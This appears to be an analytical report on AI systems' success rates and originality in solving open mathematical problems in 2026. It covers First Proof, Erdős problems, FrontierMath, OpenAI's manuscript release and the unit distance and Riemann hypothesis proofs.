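Research benchmarks are a proxy for how often AI systems solve problems that have no published answer, which people can also observe directly. Announcements are a poor guide to this rate because companies choose which results to announce. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of its model's results. Ten successes could come from twelve attempts or ten thousand, so a success rate can't be calculated from the selection alone.

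In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom explain why they built their own test by quoting Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao wrote the claim that AI can do research as a template with blanks, which must be filled in before anyone can test the claim. The blanks are the tools, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the research tasks and the success rate.

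A few trial reports include the number of problems the systems tried. Success rates in these trials range from under 1 percent to 90 percent, and much of the difference comes from how people chose the problems.

### Three rounds of First Proof

First Proof, the test that Martin Hairer helped to write, began in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians took ten questions from their own unpublished research and posted the answers in encrypted form (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*), so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. But the mathematicians knew that each question had a proof of at most five pages, a helpful feature that the questions shared with contest problems. According to The Indian Express, they also avoided questions that needed a picture, because Mohammed Abouzaid considered AI systems notoriously bad at visual reasoning.

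Anyone could work on the questions for a week, and the organisers did not formally grade the entries. In their own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI and Google did better with systems not available to the public. OpenAI first said that six of its solutions were probably correct, but lowered the number to five after outside mathematicians found that its solution to Problem 2 was wrong. Google's Aletheia produced solutions to six questions, and experts accepted most of them.

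The company results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten questions. The rules excluded human mathematical ideas, but human experts worked alongside the model that week. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the method had serious shortcomings.

The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves. They accepted only public models and harnesses (programs that call a model many times and manage its drafts and checks). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem, alongside three university harnesses. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

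Thirty referees then graded 39 solutions, which were labelled with animal names to hide their origin. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second review.

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. According to a comparison that First Proof (2026) published later, ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system solved six or seven. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from submitting anything on one problem.

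These scores are for problems that leading models could not solve quickly. Before the organisers chose the final ten, contributors gave their problems to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of those ten. Scores would probably have been higher on an unfiltered set of similar problems.

The second round also tests Alexander Wei's list, which ordered problems by how long people need to solve them. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that his geometry problem had taken a third of his working time for about two weeks, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three other mathematicians had needed four to five weeks for a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, but one system solved it using its own approach. Among problems of this length, human solving time is evidently a poor guide to how difficult a problem will be for an AI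 system.

The third round, in October 2026, allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system that declined to answer got zero, so declining was better than submitting a solution that was likely to be wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

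| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. A mathematician who has to check every answer might prefer this result to four correct answers mixed with several wrong ones.

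ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June and cost less to run. The comparison is rough because the problems were new, but the higher page limit gives no reason to think they were easier. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost about 52 times as much ($1,888 versus $36).

### What "open" means on a list of Erdős problems

Paul Erdős's problems offer a much larger sample. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists 1,217 of them. In September 2026, 652 were marked "open", which means only that Bloom knows of no solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough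 that never happened*.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Harmonic's Aristotle, formalized them in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of these supposedly open problems, Problem 397, had already appeared in the test that China used to select its 2012 IMO team. Other problems in the group were unsolved but minor, and known methods were enough to solve them.

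Google DeepMind's study from early 2026 is more informative because it covered 700 problems marked as open. A Gemini-based system attempted them and screened its own answers, and human experts then judged the remaining answers for correctness and novelty. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the study settled the status of 13 problems. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and the system appeared to have found new solutions to the other five.

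Five out of 700 is 0.7 percent. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the automatic screen may have rejected correct proofs and some of the 700 problems had presumably been solved already without anyone noticing. It could also be lower, because an older solution to one of the five may turn up.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a similar trial with formal proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean, and it settled nine, or 2.5 percent. Because some statements were parts or variants of a larger problem, the nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

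Both trials mixed famous problems with neglected ones. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved were obscure until his website publicised them, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A low overall success rate could therefore combine a fairly high rate on neglected problems with a rate near zero on famous ones.

### Open problems with a fixed list and budget

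Epoch AI has built two tests that separate significant problems from neglected ones. Its *About FrontierMath* calls the first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. The solution to each of the test's 50 problems is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. AI systems had solved two of the problems by the summer of 2026, but none in the two hardest categories, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

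Even a perfect system could not score 100 percent on this test, because the object that a problem asks for may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems are unsolvable for this reason. Two solutions are therefore 4 percent of all the problems, but 4 to 7 percent of those that probably have a solution.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Resolving any one of them would earn a person a paper in a high-level journal. The system must write its argument in Lean, so a program can check it even though nobody knows the answer. The models had no internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They got one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ended after $300 of computation or 72 hours.

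A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra's successes cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. In the same run it also disproved Problem 1, a question that Erdős had asked in 1931, but this cost $405 and so did not count. (The test had let Astra overspend because OpenAI had not yet published its prices.)

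Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. It settled five of the conjectures at least once, but all 172 attempts at 56 of the others failed. Together, the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled, compared with about $10,000 in the original run.

The 3 percent may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a system can have a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized.

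The selection also left out the significant problems that AI systems had already solved. Bloom roughly estimated that there were three to five of these by August 2026. Including them as solved would raise the share from 3 percent to between 7 and 10 percent. The higher figure is probably closer to the share of important Erdős problems that AI systems had solved by then, though it is no longer one model's score on a fixed budget.

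### OpenAI's 372 families of results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model that it did not name. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

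Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3 percent, but this overstates the success rate because a family is not always a solved problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. The rate is lower still if only results with a Lean formalization are counted, since about 42 percent of the main results have one.

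| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A main result formalized in Lean | about 156 | 3.9% |

The true number of solved problems could also be higher than 372. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out solutions to lesser problems.

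More importantly, the 4,000 is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks it should. Several mathematicians also suggested that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. A model that chooses its own questions may favour those it is more likely to solve, which would raise its success rate.

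Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few results, including one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from that procedure. These exceptions barely affect the percentage, but some are among the most impressive results and may have needed more computation than the average.

Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent. A harder list of problems could explain the fall to 9.3 percent, even if the model had not become worse. GPT-6 Astra's success rate depended heavily on the list, at 70 percent on First Proof's third set and 3 percent on Bloom's conjectures. A system with those two rates would score 9.3 percent on a list in which slightly under a tenth of the problems were like First Proof's and the rest were like Bloom's.

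### Checking the October results

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, hypotheses and a citation. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

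Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the release. The figure covers only errors that people found in the first days, so it is not an estimate of the overall error rate. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

Even when a result has a Lean formalization, someone must confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the release. Some results are easier to check than others. For example, Leech and colleagues saw little room for a mistake in the formal statement of the zeta result, because it is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

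Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed important to him and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If his view of importance were typical, the release would contain far fewer than 372 results that specialists care about, but one reader's sample cannot establish that his view is typical.

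Checking was far from complete in late November. Infobae still reported that 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalization, though its article relied mostly on October reports. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Poor writing slows the checking. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians thought understanding the whole release could take months or years.

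For now, the release is good evidence that OpenAI's model can solve many open problems, since the formalized results alone number about 156, but it is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

### Similar contest scores, different results on open problems

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got full marks on the stick-cutting problem in Cline's test of the 2026 Olympiad. But the harness built on it solved none of First Proof's problems in October, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven with a single prompt. If the two systems were equally able, the chance of all seven correct answers coming from Astra would be about 1 in 650. The referees judged the Kimi system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025.

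Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller gap. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on the 2026 Olympiad, but Siege, which uses the newer Claude Opus 5.5, solved only three First Proof problems. This comparison is less clear because Siege submitted nothing for five problems, some of which Opus 5.5 might have solved.

The results on Bloom's conjectures also show a difference in ability between Astra and GPT-5.5 that contest scores cannot. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 percent on the 2026 USAMO, so even a perfect score for Astra would have been less than two points higher. Astra settled two of the conjectures and GPT-5.5 settled none. This difference is unlikely to be luck, because Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for under $300. A model of equal ability would probably have settled at least one of them.

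This is all consistent with the close agreement between the USAMO and research benchmarks among MathArena's seven models. Those models' USAMO scores were spread widely enough to rank them, but the scores of today's leading models are too close together for that.

A model's contest score also can't be used to rank the systems that people build from it. ProofCouncil, the single-prompt entry and MerLean all used GPT-6 Astra, but they solved nine, seven and four of the ten problems respectively. With so few problems, some of that spread could be chance, but MerLean's lower score than the single-prompt entry suggests that a harness does not always improve on the model it calls.

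### From contest gold to open problems

The delay between gold-medal contest scores and success on open problems depends on what counts as success. The table measures the delay from July 2025, when OpenAI and Google reported those scores.

| Date | Result on open problems | Months after gold |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro proves several minor Erdős problems | 6 |
| February 2026 | Company systems solve about half of First Proof's ten questions | 7 |
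| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra settles 2 of Bloom's 68 conjectures | 14 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI claims 372 families of results | 15 |

Language models that write proofs won contest gold medals first, then produced results on open problems within months. Other kinds of AI system have produced new mathematical results without first having to be good at contests. An automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and Google announced AlphaEvolve's improvements on known mathematical results in May 2025, two months before the language models won gold.

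OpenAI and Google had similar delays, but they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than two independent cases would be. Both companies reached gold in the same month with language models trained by reinforcement learning, and both then worked on many of the same Erdős problems. Anthropic's delay is harder to measure. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on an Olympiad held that same month, but earlier Claude models or their close relatives had already reached gold level on IMO problems.

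During those 15 months, developers also trained newer models with more computation and built better harnesses. More people tried to solve open problems with AI, and Epoch AI says that efforts on Erdős problems had grown dramatically by the end of 2025. More attempts would produce earlier successes even if the models stayed the same.

In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-5.5 and Astra worked with the same tools on the same conjectures, so Astra's advantage must come largely from the model itself. But Astra differs from GPT-5.5 in many ways, and the test cannot show whether training on contest problems contributed to its advantage.

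Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, could provide a more independent case. Kimi K3 did very well on the 2026 Olympiad problems but had no success in First Proof's third round three months later. First Proof plans its next round for the first half of January 2027, about six months after that Olympiad. If a system built on a Moonshot model solves several problems then, Moonshot's delay will be close to OpenAI's and Google's. If it solves none, the short delays at those two companies will look more like a result of their own training and resources.

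## Whether the solutions contain new ideas

In a count of solved problems, a system gets as much credit for applying an old technique that nobody had tried on the problem as for inventing a new one. Only experts who have read a proof can tell the two apart, and they have read few AI proofs closely. The clearest exception is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) rewrote the proof for human readers in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and each added an opinion of it.

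### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points in a row give three such pairs, and the corners of a square give four. Two equilateral triangles with a shared side give five, the most that four points can have.

For large n, shrinking a square grid can increase the number of pairs at distance 1. In a grid with spacing 1, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs because each pair involves two points. Almost every point also has 12 others at distance 5, since a point 3 across and 4 up is as far away as a point 5 straight along. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size therefore gives about 6n pairs at distance 1. Shrinking the original grid by a factor of √1,105 instead gives about 16n pairs, because 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways and almost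 every point has 32 others at that distance.

Erdős chose better distances in ever larger grids and reached n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under his conjecture, the number of pairs would stay below n^1.001, or n raised to any other fixed exponent above 1, once n was large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjecture.

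OpenAI (2026) reported the disproof in May, after testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. Erdős had posed the question, and OpenAI's staff gave it to the model. But the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture was true.

### How the counterexample works

The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes factor further among these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each prime and multiplying them gives products such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are equally far from zero. With s such primes there are 2^s choices, which gives many points at the same distance from zero. However, each further prime is larger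 than the last, and the grid must grow to contain the products.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. The Gaussian integers belong to the simplest of many algebraic number fields. These fields extend the ordinary fractions, and a field's degree measures how large the extension is. In the Gaussian integers, 101 has two prime factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. In a suitable field of degree 2f, it has f pairs of factors, so this one prime gives at least 2^f choices. The model used several primes, but Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, later noticed that one is enough. The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in many dimensions. The final arrangement is this grid flattened onto the page, which Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls its "shadow".

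Suppose, with invented numbers, that each increase in f multiplies the number of points, n, by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 1.1. The number of partners per point then grows as n^(log 1.1/log 1,000), or about n^0.014. Growth at any fixed positive power of n, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture.

The first obstacle was that in most number fields, a combination of prime factors may not correspond to an actual number. Mathematicians sort the combinations into classes, and dividing one combination by another from the same class does give a number. If there are 2^s combinations and h classes, some class contains at least 2^s/h of them, so the construction works as long as h is not too large. The second obstacle was that the model needed infinitely many fields, of increasing degree, in which h stays small enough. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides them.

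The mathematicians' version of the proof takes just a few pages, but it gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014 by sharpening every step. According to The Decoder, that is a gain of roughly 1 percent each time the number of points doubles. ScienceAlert reports that the new arrangement overtakes the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points, which is far too many to draw.

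### What the experts thought was new

Nearly every ingredient of the solution had already been published. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built fields of the required kind. Coding theorists had used such fields to make error-correcting codes. Alon and colleagues say the new ingredient was letting the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

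Sawin explains that people missed this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other field and take larger and larger sets of points in it. Every field then gives exactly the bound that Erdős found, so changing the field doesn't seem to help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

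Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, thinks a person could have found the model's construction only by spending a long time on the problem, trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persisting with number fields, and knowing the relevant theory well. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of the right experts, asked to find a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If she is right, mathematicians missed the construction more because they had no reason to look for it than because they were unable to think of it.

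Arul Shankar read the model's record of its reasoning and was more impressed. The model ran quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Tsimerman also warned against calling a finished proof obvious.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it had found a disproof. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

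Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible sets. Ten bits allow about a thousand sets, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. A surprising hint should count for more bits than its length. For example, an expert who thought a conjecture had a 10 percent chance of being false would gain log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from the hint "look for a counterexample".

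For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests that an expert would need that hint, a second to generalise Erdős's grid, and a third to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Sawin, who suggested the third, doubted that it would make the rest routine. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would still be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, about the minimum number of different distances among n points, would need many more. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has yet counted the hints that either proof would need.

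Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself. He compared it to the short, clever arguments that had solved a few well-known problems, including Zeev Dvir's solution to one about sets in finite fields. Such problems may remain unsolved because specialists all share a false belief or do not know the tools of another field. Litt found this uncomfortable because it suggests that specialisation has caused mathematicians to miss some good results.

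### What people did with the idea

Four mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, soon used fields of growing degree to disprove the sum-product conjecture as well, which says that a set of numbers cannot have both few sums and few products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven different sums and nine different products, counting a number paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has only seven products but ten sums, the maximum for four numbers. More precisely, the conjecture says that a large set A must have nearly |A|² sums or nearly |A|² products, where |A| is the size of the set.

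*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) constructs sets A of real numbers for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products both stay below |A|^(2 − c), for a fixed c above zero. The construction multiplies a set with few sums by a set with few products. With ordinary numbers, the second set is a geometric progression such as 1, 2, 4, 8, whose terms spread out so fast that the method reduces both counts only slightly. Fields of high degree contain far denser sets with few products. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

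The four were inspired by OpenAI's counterexample, but say that nearly all the main ideas in their own proof came from people. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one short lemma. Lemley and Chew (2026) later confirmed that growing degree is essential by proving, in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, that the same construction obeys the conjecture in any single field.

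This follow-up is the best evidence that the unit distance proof contained a method as well as an answer. But Sawin sees serious obstacles to using the method on the unit distance problem in three dimensions or on the problem that Guth and Katz studied.

### A strip without zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in this strip have real part exactly 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a margin at the edge of the strip that became thinner with height. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has real part above 7/8, at any height. By symmetry, no zero in the strip has real part below 1/8 either.

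The result limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the error is at most about x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) if the Riemann hypothesis is true. For x = 10²⁴, these bounds are 10²¹ and 10¹².

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). That is a judgement of the result's importance, and views of its originality were less enthusiastic. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", though they add a question mark. The manuscript proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a set of exclusions, but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving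 without the full hypothesis. Both views can be right, since specialists may be astonished that existing methods can prove so much.

The Lean proof passed an independent check. On 22 October the mathematician Alexander Dunn said he believed a companion manuscript, which proves a weaker bound of 11/12, was correct. Techniques he had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to that manuscript, according to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026). Specialists were still reviewing the argument at the end of October. By then the theorem had prompted a follow-up paper, and four other manuscripts in OpenAI's release cite it.

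### A Navier–Stokes proof and its mismatched code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether they always have smooth solutions is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose decades ago, offering $1 million for each. OpenAI released a solution on 8 September 2026, together with a Lean proof. The company says that it set its model to work on the Millennium problems, spending millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

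A month later, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem by a different proof, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The mismatch therefore casts little doubt on the answer. It matters more for judging originality, because mathematicians look for new ideas in the paper, whose argument the computer has not checked.

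The source of the ideas is also disputed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies this. Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to settle the matter. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Understanding AI describes as coming from a rival effort.

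### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge announced the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on the same day. He published it as Lean code, without a conventional paper. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the formal statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

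In a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), University of Waterloo mathematician Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written proof checker without errors. Anthropic researchers then cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein had found no errors in the short version by 26 November, and Andrew Sutherland's own checks were also favourable, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

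The proof is therefore very probably correct, but people do not yet understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still depends on 13 statements that it does not prove. In early December, International Business Times reported that the Fields medallist James Maynard had said no human yet fully understood the proof, and that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

The main evidence about who had the ideas is a letter by Alpöge, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's method for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To bound the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts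 m times, there are at most D/m solutions. Derivatives show how many times a zero is repeated. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for them.

Alpöge writes that he decided to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and chose the part of number theory in which to imitate them. He and Claude then looked for a substitute for repeated zeros in long chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge singles out this proposal as the step that would astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of comparable moments.

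If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude supplied important ideas within a plan that a person had made. The choice of direction was a hint in Gowers's sense, and perhaps a very valuable one. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, and no one else involved has described the collaboration. His timeline begins with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so AI-generated mathematics from OpenAI seems to have contributed to Anthropic's within six weeks. Before that, Anthropic had not seen a way to prove the hypothesis in its own work. When Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the central line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent in August, Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof.

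### Results, methods and theories

Novel research can add a result, a method, a question or a theory. The table gives the strongest claim the evidence supports for each.

| Case | New result | New method | New question or theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Yes | Yes, in a modest sense: known tools in a new setting, which people then reused | No |
| Zeros above 7/8 | Yes, if the Lean proof is sound | Possibly the new sieve | No |
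| Navier–Stokes | Probably | Unclear while the paper and code differ | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, if the Lean proof is sound | Probably, but people have not yet isolated it | Too early to tell |

The first two rows give good support to the argument that AI systems only recombine known methods. Hairer said in February that he had seen no genuinely new idea from a language model, and a determined sceptic could still say so after the unit distance proof. Bloom attributes AI's most surprising successes to great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, gives a similar account of an AI proof in his own area. He writes that the proof begins where his 2016 paper stopped and goes further with tricks that specialists in other fields probably know between them.

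The usual reply is that mathematicians also admire people for linking areas that others developed, as Ribet and Wiles did in their work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Hardly any mathematician would be original if relying on earlier work ruled out originality. Shankar called the unit distance argument a very "human" proof, and Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London regards the Riemann proof as largely a "victory of human mathematics" because it relies on structures that people built, according to Vedomosti's *FT*.

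Gowers's measure makes this a question of degree. If a proof needs 20 bits of hints, there are about a million possible sets of hints. A person who finds the proof probably had some sense of where to look, but a system that can make a million attempts may not have needed one. The same proof can therefore be weaker evidence of insight in an AI system than in a person. This kind of search could not find proofs that need far longer hints, so a system that found them would need better judgement about where to look.

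The sceptical argument that explains an AI result partly by its being a counterexample has weakened since Gowers applied it to the unit distance result. According to Leech and colleagues, counterexamples had settled only 78 of the 372 problems (21 percent) in OpenAI's release by October. Most of the other solutions were general proofs, which are harder to attribute to a lucky find, although many have yet to be checked.

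A model's paper also does not reliably show which ideas were the model's own. Wood points out that when a person fails to cite related work, readers assume the person did not know it. That assumption is less safe for a language model, which has trained on much of the literature. OpenAI's unit distance paper left out closely related work that the model may have seen in training.

### Asking questions and building theories

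In the cases above, people had asked the main question long before any model tried to answer it. In May, OpenAI wrote that people choose the problems that matter. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that for the October release, OpenAI gave its model a long list of problems and instructed it in the prompts to present a full solution even where a problem was "open".

Models do choose smaller questions along the way. A system working toward a distant theorem must decide which lemma to prove next, and Claude made this kind of choice when it set the length of its chain of theta lifts. The October results also build on one another. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and that proof depends on two other new results from the same release. This is more than contests require, but the goal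 was still a famous old problem.

Theory-building is harder to judge because a theory's value can take years to become clear. In May, Litt noted that many people in his area work on long programmes instead of single problems, and that AI had barely affected them. In October, Vamsi Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes". However, completing a programme that people designed is different from starting one that others choose to join, and there is no clear example of an AI system doing the latter. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

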